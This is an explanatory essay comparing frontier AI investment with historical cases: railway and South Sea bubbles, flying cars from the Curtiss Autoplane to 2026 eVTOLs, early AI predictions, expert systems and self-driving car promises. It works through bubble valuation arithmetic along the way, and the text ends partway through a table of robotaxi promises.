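# Frontier AI: General-Purpose Technology or Speculative Bubble? The Flying-Car Comparison and Other Historical Cases

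## What a general-purpose technology is and what a bubble is

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the products built on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on their own. Running these models takes data centers full of specialized chips. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) cites estimates that put spending on this infrastructure as high as $800 billion a year. People disagree about what that money is buying. Some compare AI with electricity, which ended up in nearly every home and workplace, while others compare it with the flying car, which inventors have promised for about a century and which almost nobody owns.

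The argument mixes three separate questions: whether the technology works and people use it, whether the assets tied to it cost more than they are worth, and whether the promised dates are right. A technology can work as promised and still bankrupt its investors, or arrive twenty years later than predicted. The economist Rajan (2026), for instance, in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, has no doubt that AI tools will transform work but thinks the euphoria in the stock market may not be justified.

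Usefulness and overpricing in particular are easy to mistake for opposites. They can occur in any combination:

| | Assets overpriced | Assets not overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely useful** | British railways, 1840s | US health companies, late 1970s |
| **Not widely useful** | South Sea Company, 1720 | Flying cars, twentieth century |

According to Krugman's *Technology Bubbles* (2025), enthusiasts for Britain's railways were right that the technology would transform the economy, but railway stocks still lost most of their value. Shares in US health companies more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, which might have looked like a mania, but they then gained over 65% a year on average for the next three years. The South Sea Company had no new technology to offer. It was a British firm that took over government debt and held trading rights in South America that came to little.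 Its shares rose about tenfold within months and then lost at least 70% of their peak value, according to *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Flying cars were neither a transformative technology nor a bubble, since prototypes flew but hardly anyone bought one, and no great stock-market boom formed around them.

The classification of the health companies is provisional. A continued rise in share prices is evidence, but not proof, that the earlier price was not too high.

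### Three criteria for a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology in the 1990s. It spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling. It also makes further invention easier, so the firms that adopt it develop new products and processes. Many useful technologies, such as the dishwasher, have much narrower effects. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the historical examples of general-purpose technologies.

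The last two criteria reinforce each other. Better chips make new kinds of software possible, and sales of that software fund the next generation of chips. The National Science Board attributes sustained economic growth to this loop, and economists treat these technologies as a separate class because of it.

Many economists already classify AI as a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) groups it with the steam engine, electricity and the computer. For any young technology, though, the label is partly a forecast, because the technology has not yet had time to reach most sectors. The criteria also do not cover profit or timing, which an investor would want to know about. If suppliers compete hard enough, their customers may keep nearly all of the gain.

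### What makes a price a bubble

In everyday speech, a bubble is a price that shoots up and then collapses. The historian Charles Kindleberger defined it similarly in 1978, as a rapid and unsustainable rise that eventually implodes. But whether a rise is unsustainable becomes clear only in hindsight. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) searched decades of US industry returns for steep run-ups. *Why Bubbles Occur* reports that they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years, both outright and relative to the market. The price fell by 40% or more within the next two years in 21 of these cases and kept rising in the other 19.

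Economists therefore tend to define a bubble by the level of the price and not by its path. The benchmark is fundamental value: what an asset is worth if one counts only the cash it will pay its owners, discounted for time and risk. To discount a payment is to divide it by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the yearly return that investors require. At 10%, a payment of 110 due in a year is worth 100 now. Add up all the future payments, discounted in this way, and the sum is the fundamental value. Whatever remains of the price is the bubble:

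price = fundamental value + bubble component

*Bubbles*, a dictionary entry by Brunnermeier (2008), gives the usual reason people pay for the bubble component of a price, which is that they expect to resell the asset for even more. That expectation makes the bubble speculative, and it also means that the bubble component cannot stay constant.

For example, a share might cost 100, of which 60 is fundamental value and 40 is bubble, when investors require a return of 10% a year. The company pays a steady dividend of 6 a year, which is a 10% return on the 60. The other 40 earns no dividend, so its whole return has to come from a rising price. It must grow to 44 after one year, 48.4 after two and about 104 after ten. A bubble of this kind cannot level off, because if buyers stop expecting this growth, owners are left earning 6 a year on a share they could sell for 100, and that 100 would earn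 10 a year elsewhere. Owners then sell, and the price falls toward 60.

If buyers know that the bubble might burst, it has to grow faster still. With a 20% chance of collapse each year, the bubble component must rise by 37.5% each year it survives (1.10 divided by 0.80) for buyers to earn 10% on average. A bubble component of 40 would grow to 55 after one year and about 970 after ten, but it has only a roughly one in nine chance of lasting that long.

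Such growth has a limit. Brunnermeier points out that a bubble growing faster than the economy would eventually exceed all the wealth available to buy it. Anyone who knew when the last sale would take place would refuse to buy then, so nobody would want to buy at the sale before it either, and so on back to the present. If all investors were rational and shared the same information, this reasoning would prevent most bubbles.

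Real investors disagree, however, and disagreement makes bubbles possible. According to *Why Bubbles Occur*, a buyer may knowingly pay more than an asset is worth, believing that someone with a different opinion will pay more later. Skeptics do not always push the price back down, because betting against a bubble too early is expensive. Brunnermeier notes that hedge funds were heavily invested in high-priced technology stocks between 1998 and 2000. The presence of sophisticated investors in a boom is therefore weak evidence that its prices are sound.

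### Why fundamental value is hard to observe

In practice nobody knows an asset's fundamental value, though all of this assumes that someone knows it is 60. *Why Bubbles Occur* uses the example of a house, whose fundamental value depends on the rent it could fetch in 20, 50 or 100 years, which in turn depends on where people will want to live then.

Small changes in assumptions can greatly change an estimate of fundamental value. Suppose that a company will pay a dividend of 5 next year, that the dividend will grow by 5% a year forever, and that investors require a return of 10%. The fundamental value is 5 / (0.10 − 0.05), or 100. If the share trades at 167, two fifths of the price is a bubble on these assumptions. But the fundamental value would be about 167 if investors required a return of only 8%, or if dividends grew by 7% a year. Analysts can disagree about whether there is a bubble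 because they can't observe either the return investors require or future dividend growth.

This is an instance of what Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called the joint-hypothesis problem. To test whether a price is right, one needs a model of the right price, including the return investors should require for the risk. Any test is therefore a test of the market and the model together, and when they disagree, the data do not show which is wrong. Fama argued that price data alone cannot distinguish irrational bubbles from sound reasons for investors to require higher returns in some years than in others, because both would produce long swings in share prices.

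AI shares present the same difficulty. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) observes that if an AI share looks expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may have left out a valuable source of future growth. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), for example, the economist Jason Furman recalls deciding in April 2017 that Tesla was a massive bubble, because the stock market valued it above Ford and above General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. Tesla's shares have since risen by about 2,000%.

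A common shortcut is to compare a share's price with the company's current earnings, which are known, but this can also mislead. O'Mahony (2026), in *'The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble'*, reported in September that US technology shares had become cheaper by this measure even as their prices rose, because earnings were rising faster. For example, if a share rises from 100 to 150 while yearly earnings per share rise from 4 to 7.5, its price falls from 25 times earnings to 20 times. But if those earnings depend on other companies' boom-time spending and drop back to 4 when the spending stops, someone who bought at 150 has paid 37.5 times earnings.

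Talk of bubbles can still be meaningful despite the joint-test problem. Greenwood and colleagues, replying to Fama, agree with him that a steep run-up does not, on average, predict unusually low returns. But they found that a crash is much more likely after one, and that signs such as volatility, heavy trading and a rush of new share issues help predict which booms will end in a crash. An observer can therefore have good reason to worry without knowing what the asset is worth. Such evidence is still indirect. Blanchard and Watson (1982), in *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets*, described the results of tests on assets like gold, whose full returns are hard to observe, as "circumstantial evidence at best".

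### How delay alone destroys value

A delay reduces what a technology is worth to investors even if it eventually pays them everything they expected. Suppose a technology will pay its backers 100, once, in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, that payment is worth 100 / 1.10^10 today, or about 39. If it comes in twenty years instead, it is worth about 15 today. The ten-year delay removes about 60% of the present value, and the payment would have to be about 2.6 times as large to make up for it.

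The same proportion holds for a stream of income that starts ten years late, whatever the original start date. The proportion depends on the discount rate: a ten-year delay removes about 39% of the value at a rate of 5%, and about 75% at 15%. For the same reason, assets whose profits are expected far in the future lose the most value when interest rates rise. If the discount rate rises from 8% to 10%, a payment due in two years loses less than 4% of its present value, and a payment due in twenty years loses about 31%. MarketWatch's *AI stocks haven't played by the normal valuation rules* (2026) reports that Michel Lerner, a strategist at the bank UBS, warned in October that the high valuations of AI stocks had begun to matter because rates were higher.

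By economists' definition, an investor who paid 39 because they sincerely expected the money in ten years did not take part in a speculative bubble. The price matched the cash that people expected, but the expectation was wrong. Heavy losses after a technology boom can therefore come from a bubble, a bad forecast of the date, or both.

### The main positions on AI

The commentators below mostly agree that AI is useful, and differ over what its assets are worth.

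The economist Roubini (2026) argues in *The AI boom is not a bubble* that AI is a productive technology at a defensible price. Ma reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Roubini expects AI to help raise the growth rate the US economy can sustain to 4% a year by 2030 and perhaps to 10% within 25 years.

Wang and Chen argue that the technology is real and that bubbles have formed in some layers of the industry. They see solid earnings at the largest publicly traded suppliers of AI infrastructure, but bubble-like pricing among privately held model developers, low-profit application companies and speculative data-center projects.

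Roach (2026) argues in *More to the Story than Nvidia* that the boom is mostly a bubble and that a bust is coming. He objects to the "unrealistic value" that markets place on the technology's expected returns, not to the technology itself.

The remaining position is that AI could change the economy so much that ordinary valuation fails. SpaceX, which now sells itself to investors as an AI company as well as a rocket maker, comes close to this position. Landymore cites its forecast of as much as $26.5 trillion in eventual AI sales, more than China's annual output. Furman describes the logic as "small probabilities of infinity", meaning that even a slim chance that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes over most of the economy could justify its share price. He offers this as a reason to doubt his suspicion of a bubble, but does not claim that it is true.

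## Flying cars, 1917 to 2026

A flying car, in the original sense, is a vehicle that its owner can both drive on roads and fly. Inventors have built working examples since the 1930s, but no model has sold more than a handful. In the past decade companies have also used the name for eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, although most of these cannot drive on roads. Most of the earlier machines flew, so they must have failed for some reason other than the idea being impossible.

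### From the Autoplane to AeroMobil

The American aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss exhibited his Autoplane in New York in February 1917. It had an aluminum body, detachable wings and seats for a pilot and two passengers. A Quartz history of the flying car says it made a few short hops, but Smithsonian magazine's *So That's What Flying Cars Are For* says it never flew. The United States entered the First World War two months after the exhibition, and Curtiss's company turned to conventional military aircraft.

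Waldo Waterman's Arrowbile, a tailless two-seater, first flew in February 1937. Three of them set out from Santa Monica for the air races in Cleveland. One made a forced landing in Arizona, and the other two arrived. The design grew out of a government competition for a $700 airplane, but Waterman priced the Arrowbile at $3,000. It attracted few buyers, and production stopped in 1938 after five vehicles. Waterman kept refining the design and won an experimental certificate in 1957, but by then, in the Smithsonian's judgment, the market had vanished.

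Henry Ford had tried a simpler idea in 1926 with the Flivver, a small airplane meant to do for flying what the Model T had done for driving. He dropped it in 1928 after a crash killed his test pilot and friend Harry Brooks. Ford nevertheless predicted that "a combination airplane and motorcar is coming." Quartz dates the remark to 1940, but Smithsonian magazine dates it to the 1920s.

The aircraft manufacturer Convair had far more money than Waterman. Its ConvAirCar, a fiberglass car with a detachable wing and a 190-horsepower engine, first flew on November 15, 1947. Three days later it ran out of fuel and crash-landed near San Diego. Convair flew a second prototype in January 1948 and then canceled the program.

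Moulton Taylor's Aerocar came closest to success. The driver towed the wings and propeller in a trailer and could attach them in 15 minutes. Taylor flew a prototype in 1949 and obtained federal certification in 1956. A defense manufacturer agreed to mass-produce the Aerocar if Taylor could collect 500 orders, but he got only about half that many. In the 1970s Ford commissioned a study, which estimated potential sales at 25,000 a year. But federal officials worried about thousands of commuters in the sky, and new road-safety rules would have made the vehicle too heavy to fly. Taylor and his partners built six Aerocars in all.

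Paul Moller spent more than 50 years on the M400 Skycar, which he said would take off vertically and travel at over 400 miles per hour. It never achieved free flight. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Moller and his company for civil fraud. It alleged that they had raised about $5.1 million from more than 500 investors by selling unregistered stock and had made false statements about the Skycar's prospects. Moller settled and paid a $50,000 penalty, and the company went dormant in 2015.

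Graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Terrafugia in 2006 with a more modest plan. Its Transition was a light airplane with folding wings that could be driven home from the airport. A prototype flew in 2009, and by 2018 co-founder Carl Dietrich was promising a production model in 2019 for just under $500,000. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, issued the Transition an airworthiness certificate in January 2021. Within four weeks the company laid off 80 to 100 US employees, and its Chinese owner, Geely, moved operations to China.

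The Slovak company AeroMobil aimed at the luxury market, with a price of 1.2 to 1.5 million euros. A prototype went into a spin and crashed in 2015, though the pilot walked away. The chief executive projected deliveries by 2018, then by 2020, then by 2023. The company closed in February 2023 after failing to raise more money.

### Why so few people wanted one

Cars and airplanes need conflicting designs. A car should be narrow enough for a lane and strong enough to survive a collision, while an airplane should be light and have long wings. The aerospace engineer Ella Atkins told Popular Science that carrying airplane parts hardly affects a car, but carrying car parts badly impairs an airplane. In a 2017 report carried by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, the aviation consultant Richard Aboulafia called the combination "a perfectly inadequate plane crossed with a perfectly inadequate car." The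 1970s safety rules made this compromise worse for the Aerocar, and the Transition became road-legal only because regulators let it exceed the weight limit for its class of aircraft.

Vertical takeoff avoids the runway but takes a great deal of power. A car's wheels support its weight without using any energy, whereas a hovering aircraft has to hold itself up by pushing air downward. The minimum power this takes is

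P = W × √(W / (2ρA))

where W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the density of air and A is the area its rotors sweep. A one-tonne machine with a rotor seven meters across, roughly the size of a small helicopter's, needs at least 100 kilowatts to hover. If the rotor is only two meters across, about the width of a car, the minimum rises to 350 kilowatts. An ordinary car needs something like 15 to cruise on a highway. Wings are far more economical once an aircraft is moving, so many eVTOLs take off on rotors and then change over to wings in midair, which is a difficult maneuver in itself. Batteries add to the problem because they store much less energy per kilogram than gasoline. Terrafugia planned a hybrid engine for this reason.

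Flying cars also need pilots. The Transition required only a 20-hour sport-pilot license, but that is still more training than most drivers would accept, and bad weather would ground many who got one. A taxi service could hire professionals, but Zach Lovering, who led an eVTOL project at Airbus, said in 2018 that the United States had about 25,000 commercial pilots qualified for vertical-takeoff aircraft and that a full-scale service would need hundreds of thousands. Developers therefore hoped for aircraft that fly themselves. Dietrich expected the FAA to want a million hours of proven flight before it let such a system carry passengers.

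Noise limits where these aircraft can land. According to Smithsonian magazine, noise is by far the most common reason people resent light airplanes. Mark Moore, an engineer at Uber, argued that many small electric rotors would be quieter than one large one. Kurt Robinson, whose company makes light helicopters, doubted this because the blades make much of the noise and smaller ones may spin faster. If neighbors won't tolerate a landing site, passengers have to walk or drive from a more distant one and lose some of the time they saved by flying.

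Mechanical failure is far more dangerous in the air. A motorist who runs out of fuel can pull over, but the pilot of the ConvAirCar had to crash-land. Regulators therefore require manufacturers to prove that an aircraft is safe before they sell it, and most of the cost is the same regardless of how many they sell. If certification cost $50 million, it would add $200,000 to the cost of each of the roughly 250 Aerocars that Taylor had orders for. At the 25,000 a year in Ford's study, it would add $2,000 to each if spread over one year's production, and less if spread over several years.

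Low sales keep the price of a flying car high, which in turn discourages buyers. A flying car also has to compete with an ordinary car and an ordinary airplane bought separately. The Virginia Department of Aviation estimated that a Transition would have cost $350,000 to $400,000. A new Cessna 172, the best-selling airplane of all time, cost about $400,000 in 2018, and a used one cost about a tenth of that. A used Cessna and a good car to leave at the airport would together have cost much less than a Transition.

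Helicopters already exist and can land in cities, so they help test whether high prices alone can keep people on the ground. São Paulo has terrible traffic and a serious crime problem, which give its wealthy residents strong reasons to fly. Aboulafia pointed out that the city has one of the highest rates of helicopter use in the world, yet sees only dozens of flights a day because they are too expensive. However, in 2016 a Bloomberg writer paid $63 to fly from northern São Paulo to the airport on a trial Uber service, a trip that took ten minutes instead of an hour by car. That suggests there is demand at a low enough price, though one trial fare does not show that anyone could run a profitable service at that price.

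### Hall's case for a technology stopped by regulation

The engineer J. Storrs Hall rejects most of this explanation. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he argues that flying cars were technically and economically feasible decades ago, and that politics and culture stopped them. Jason Crawford's favorable review for The Roots of Progress, *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, describes how Hall learned to fly, modeled the engineering tradeoffs and compared travel times. Hall concluded that flying cars would exist by now if sustained work on them had continued past the 1970s.

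Hall first argues that flying cars would bring a large benefit. An airline passenger today needs one vehicle to reach the airport, the airplane, and another vehicle at the far end, which is why a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles takes half a day even though the flight takes 90 minutes. Hall also cites research finding that people in all societies travel for about an hour a day, however fast they move. Someone who travels half an hour each way at 30 miles per hour can reach anything within 15 miles. At 120 miles per hour, the radius is 60 miles and the area is 16 times as large, with correspondingly more jobs, shops and friends. Most of the value would therefore come from trips that people do not make today.

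His historical argument has several stages. The Great Depression left few people able to buy a private airplane, the Second World War diverted the aircraft industry, and regulation then crippled private aviation just as it might have recovered. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, by an anonymous reader of that blog, relays some of his cases:

- The government took over Harold Pitcairn's helicopter patents during the war and did not return them as promised. Pitcairn spent the rest of his life in court, and won 17 years after his death.
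- Robert Fulton had a successful prototype, but his backers withdrew, discouraged by the apparently endless cost of meeting government production standards.
- Bruce Hallock sold an airplane to a missionary group in Peru, and the authorities arrested him as an arms trafficker.
- Taylor was still negotiating with Ford in 1975 when, by his own account, the FAA and the Department of Transportation turned the Aerocar down because "everybody would have one" and they could not handle the traffic.

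Hall also blames lawsuits, which he thinks destroyed the American light-airplane industry around 1980. When crash victims can sue the maker of any aircraft still flying, the maker has to add the expected cost of lawsuits to the price of new aircraft. This part of the argument is plausible, but Hall overstates the wider damage. He cites an estimate that the US liability system costs about 2% of national output and infers that the economy would otherwise be twice its present size. Crawford's review includes a correction from the economics writer Noah Smith, who points out that Hall confuses saving 2% of output with growing 2% faster. The saving would make the economy about 2% larger, whereas doubling it would take an extra two percentage points of growth every year for about 35 years.

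The broadest part of the book is about energy. Hall calls the long-term growth in total energy use, about 7% a year, the "Henry Adams curve" after the American writer who noticed it. At that rate, energy use doubles roughly every ten years. The trend broke in the 1970s, when American energy use per person flattened. Hall attributes the break to the regulation of nuclear power and to a culture that had become suspicious of using more energy. Computers kept improving because they needed no more power than 1970s technology could supply, but flying cars would have needed much more.

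The reviewers accept different parts of Hall's argument. Crawford had assumed that flying cars were a bad idea in practice, and the book changed his mind. He was less convinced by Hall's claim that prosperity left people looking for fulfillment in activism, since it does not explain why they chose to campaign against technology. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer also came to think that technical feasibility was never the obstacle, and valued the detailed cases, but found the political analysis the weakest part of the book. Seliger's review, also titled *Where Is My Flying Car?*, made the most basic objection, that flying is hard, takes a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. If so, experiments may have slowed down because of these difficulties, and the regulations may partly be a response to them.

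The Henry Adams curve is weak evidence about why flying cars never became common. A shortage of cheap energy could have prevented them, but the absence of flying cars and other energy-intensive machines would also have helped to flatten the curve. The failures of individual flying-car projects are better evidence.

Regulation had little to do with the failure of the earliest flying cars. War interrupted the Autoplane, Waterman's Arrowbile cost more than four times its target price, and Convair gave up within months of a crash. Hall can reasonably blame the Depression for some of Waterman's trouble, but that is separate from the argument about regulators.

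His account fits the postwar cases better. Taylor waited seven years for certification, and Fulton lost his backers over the cost of compliance. The Ford negotiations are Hall's best case, because a large manufacturer was interested and the government was an obstacle. But the 25,000 sales were a forecast, and Taylor had found about 250 orders when he asked for them. The officials' concern was also reasonable, since nobody had a system for managing thousands of private aircraft over a city.

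The later failures fit Hall's account badly. Moller could not get the Skycar to fly untethered. Terrafugia received its weight exemptions and its certificate, then cut its staff almost immediately. AeroMobil, in another country with different courts, ran out of money while asking more than a million euros per vehicle.

On this evidence, price and limited usefulness explain most of the failures, and regulation explains why one or two promising projects ended when they did. Hall could still be right about the longer run, because lighter rules in the 1950s might have let manufacturers sell more aircraft, learn from them and lower the price. A list of individual failures can't rule that out.

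### Air taxis and other eVTOLs in December 2026

The newer companies have mostly given up on driving. An air taxi carries passengers between fixed landing sites, so it doesn't need bumpers and passengers don't need a license. Uber popularized the idea in 2016 and 2017 through its Uber Elevate division. Uber's product chief, Jeff Holden, described pushing a button for a 15-minute flight from San Francisco to San Jose, a trip that can take two and a half hours by car. He hoped the price would eventually match that of UberX, the company's standard car service. Uber planned trials in Dallas and Los Angeles for 2020 and expected to turn them into mass transportation between 2023 and 2025.

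Nobody bought an eVTOL air-taxi ticket in 2026, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review by the trade publication Aviation International News. Uber Elevate originally expected service to begin in 2023. The manufacturer Joby Aviation bought Elevate in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. By December 2026, the FAA had not granted any eVTOL type certification, the design approval that an airline-style service normally requires.

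Joby and Archer Aviation now aim to carry their first passengers in 2027, under special permissions granted before type certification, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). Joby may do so only once FAA test pilots start flying its aircraft for certification. It expects those pilots to begin training in the first half of 2027 and says the tests typically take six to 18 months. If the tests began in mid-2027, they would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Archer is further behind. It has not yet flown its Midnight aircraft from a hover into winged flight with a pilot on board, which Joby did in April 2025.

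The companies are making progress despite the delays. Joby's launch date was three years away in 2021 and is about a year away in late 2026, so five years of work have brought it about two years closer. American companies also fly real missions under an FAA pilot program that covers 28 states. In July two electric airplanes from Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore, but those airplanes use runways. The program's cargo flights show that electric aircraft can do useful work, but not that anyone can run a passenger service from city rooftops.

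China has gone further with passengers. EHang, based in Guangzhou, makes the EH216-S, a small eVTOL with no pilot on board. The aircraft has type, production and airworthiness certificates from the Chinese regulator, and its operators are certified too. *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reported over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. People can book a ride there in a public park through a phone app, but these are still trial flights. In July, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reported that the site did not yet have permission to sell tickets to the public.

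EHang had expected that permission in 2026, but in late June a piloted light airplane had a serious accident elsewhere in China, and regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude flying. EHang's chief executive said the accident had no direct connection with the company's aircraft but had delayed the approval in Hefei. In August EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for the year, having earned 104 million in the first half, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026). Hall could cite this as regulators holding back a working machine, and Seliger as an example of what a crash does to public trust.

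EHang's totals are nonetheless large for this industry. The company delivered 36 aircraft in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the number of Arrowbiles and Aerocars ever built combined. Its EH216 series has made nearly 100,000 flights. Even if each had lasted 20 minutes, they would total about 33,000 hours, a thirtieth of the million hours that Dietrich thought the FAA would want. EHang's shares, meanwhile, fell from a peak of almost $130 in 2021 to below $5 by late August 2026.

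The vehicle closest to a flying car that a private buyer could own is the Land Aircraft Carrier from Aridge, an affiliate of the Chinese electric-car maker Xpeng. It is a truck with a two-seat electric aircraft folded into the back. In *This Chinese Company Just Took A Big Step Towards Flying Cars Becoming a Reality*, Adorno (2026) describes watching the aircraft fly for about five minutes in Guangzhou in November. It can stay up for at most 20 minutes, and the truck can recharge it six times, at about half an hour per charge. Chinese rules currently keep it below 394 feet, though its designers intended it to reach 8,200. Because the truck stays on the ground, the aircraft does not have to carry the parts of a car, which avoids the compromise that troubled Waterman and Taylor.

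Xpeng plans to mass-produce its flying car in 2027. 서 (2026), in the Korean news report *구조현장 날아서 간다”… 中 샤오펑, 내년 '하늘 나는 차' 출시 예고*, gives a price of about 400 million won, very roughly $300,000, and says the first uses will be leisure and rescue work. By August 2026 the company's factory had produced its 1,000th electric propulsion system, according to Xinhua's *ARIDGE's 1,000th flying car propulsion system rolls off production line in Guangdong* (2026). The car will still be closer to an expensive recreational vehicle than to a new way of getting to work.

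The table compares these aircraft with the flying car of popular imagination.

| | Owner | Drives on roads | Takes off from | Flown by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flying car as promised** | The traveler | Yes | Home, or close to it | The traveler |
| **Joby and Archer air taxis** | An operating company | No | Fixed landing sites | A professional pilot |
| **EHang EH216-S** | An operating company | No | Fixed sites, such as a park | Software |
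| **Xpeng Land Aircraft Carrier** | The traveler | Only the truck | Open places the truck can reach | The traveler, with software |

An air taxi trip also involves the three vehicles that Hall wanted to eliminate, because passengers have to get to one landing site and away from another. If that takes 20 minutes at each end, including boarding, Holden's 15-minute flight to San Jose becomes a 55-minute trip. That would save a lot of time in heavy traffic, when the drive takes two and a half hours, but little on a clear road, when it takes about an hour.

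## Missed deadlines in artificial intelligence and self-driving cars

Most of the flying cars flew but found few buyers. By contrast, governments and companies were eager to pay for early artificial intelligence, but the machines could not do what their inventors had promised. For about a decade, self-driving cars seemed to have the same problem.

### The first predictions, 1956 to 1973

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, whose organizers thought ten scientists could make "a significant advance" in two months. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in the journal *Operations Research* that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." In his 1965 book *The Shape of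 Automation*, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do." Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm."

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, nearly thirty years after the deadline. In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. No machine in 1985 came close to doing all human work.

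Chess shows how far early computers were from having enough speed. A player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking n moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining about 35^n positions. Two moves ahead gives 1,225 positions, four gives 1.5 million and ten gives 2.8 quadrillion. Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program, which ran on one of IBM's largest computers, considered only seven candidate moves at each step and looked four moves ahead. It examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly 34 million times the rate of Bernstein's program. A gain of that size takes about 25 doublings, or nearly 40 years at one doubling every 18 months. Simon and Newell had expected cleverer, more human-like search to make up for slow machines, but this never happened in chess.

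Other tasks, such as translation, posed the same difficulty and lacked chess's fixed rules. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. The Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert thought practical translation might be three to five years away. By 1966 the US government had spent about $20 million on the research, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that human translators were still cheaper and better. Most of the funding then stopped.

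In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the whole field for the Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973. He praised some work on industrial automation and on models of the brain but criticized the attempt to combine them in a general-purpose robot. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised." He put much of the blame on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possibilities that the chess figures illustrate. Programs that could handle a table of toy blocks failed when there were more objects and more possible actions. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organizers, replied that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He was right, but they had not found a general way around it, and the council cut its support for AI at most British universities.

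### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next boom began with a more modest promise. An expert system applies a specialist's knowledge through if-then rules, which engineers write by hand after interviewing the specialist. The best known, XCON, went into use in 1980, checking and completing customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Published estimates of its savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year. Other companies wanted similar systems. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook.

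Part of that money went to firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which built computers designed to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. A single machine could cost well over $50,000. By 1987 ordinary workstations ran Lisp about as well and cost much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. That market had been worth about half a billion dollars, according to histories of the field. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics followed in 1993.

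Expert systems became harder to maintain as they grew. XCON started with fewer than 800 rules. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had 6,200, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. Any two rules may conflict, and the number of possible pairs had grown from fewer than 320,000 to about 19 million. An expert system also contained no knowledge beyond its rules, so it could give absurd answers to slightly unusual questions. Even good advice did not guarantee that a system would be used. Stanford's MYCIN recommended antibiotics, and in a 1979 test outside specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, yet no hospital adopted it for routine use. XCON was worth its cost because one company had an expensive, narrow and repetitive problem, but there were fewer such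 problems than investors had assumed.

Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 and aimed to produce computers that could converse in ordinary language, translate, interpret pictures and reason from large stores of knowledge. They would do this by running programs made of logical statements on many processors at once. The plan alarmed other governments. Britain responded with a £350 million program, and the US military with one that cost about $1 billion over a decade.

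Japan had spent more than $400 million on the project by June 1992, when Andrew Pollack of the New York Times reported its end. The engineers had built machines with hundreds of processors that performed over 100 million logical inferences a second. They had also produced a programming language and some prototypes for legal reasoning and genetics. But the machines could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Computing power can't have been the only obstacle, because the hardware roughly met the planners' target. Nobody had found a way to write down the everyday knowledge that a conversation requires, and without it few customers had any use for a very fast logic machine.

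### Promises of self-driving cars

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and within two years its cars had completed ten difficult routes of 100 miles each. Carmakers and taxi companies soon announced their own dates for self-driving cars.

| Date | Company and executive | Promise | What happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sept. 2012** | Google, Sergey Brin | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | In 2017, selected families near Phoenix got rides with a safety driver aboard |
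| **Aug. 2013** | Nissan, Carlos Ghosn | Self-driving cars ready for the mass market by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance only |
| **Aug. 2016** | Ford, Mark Fields | Taxis with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | None; Ford had postponed its service to 2022 |
| **Sept. 2016** | Lyft, John Zimmer | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
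| **Oct. 2016** | Tesla, Elon Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
| **Nov. 2017** | General Motors, Dan Ammann | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch, and opened to the public in 2022 |
| **Mar. 2018** | Waymo, John Krafcik | Up to 20,000 Jaguars from 2020 to 2022, enough for a million trips a day | A fleet of hundreds |
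| **Apr. 2019** | Tesla, Elon Musk | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None |

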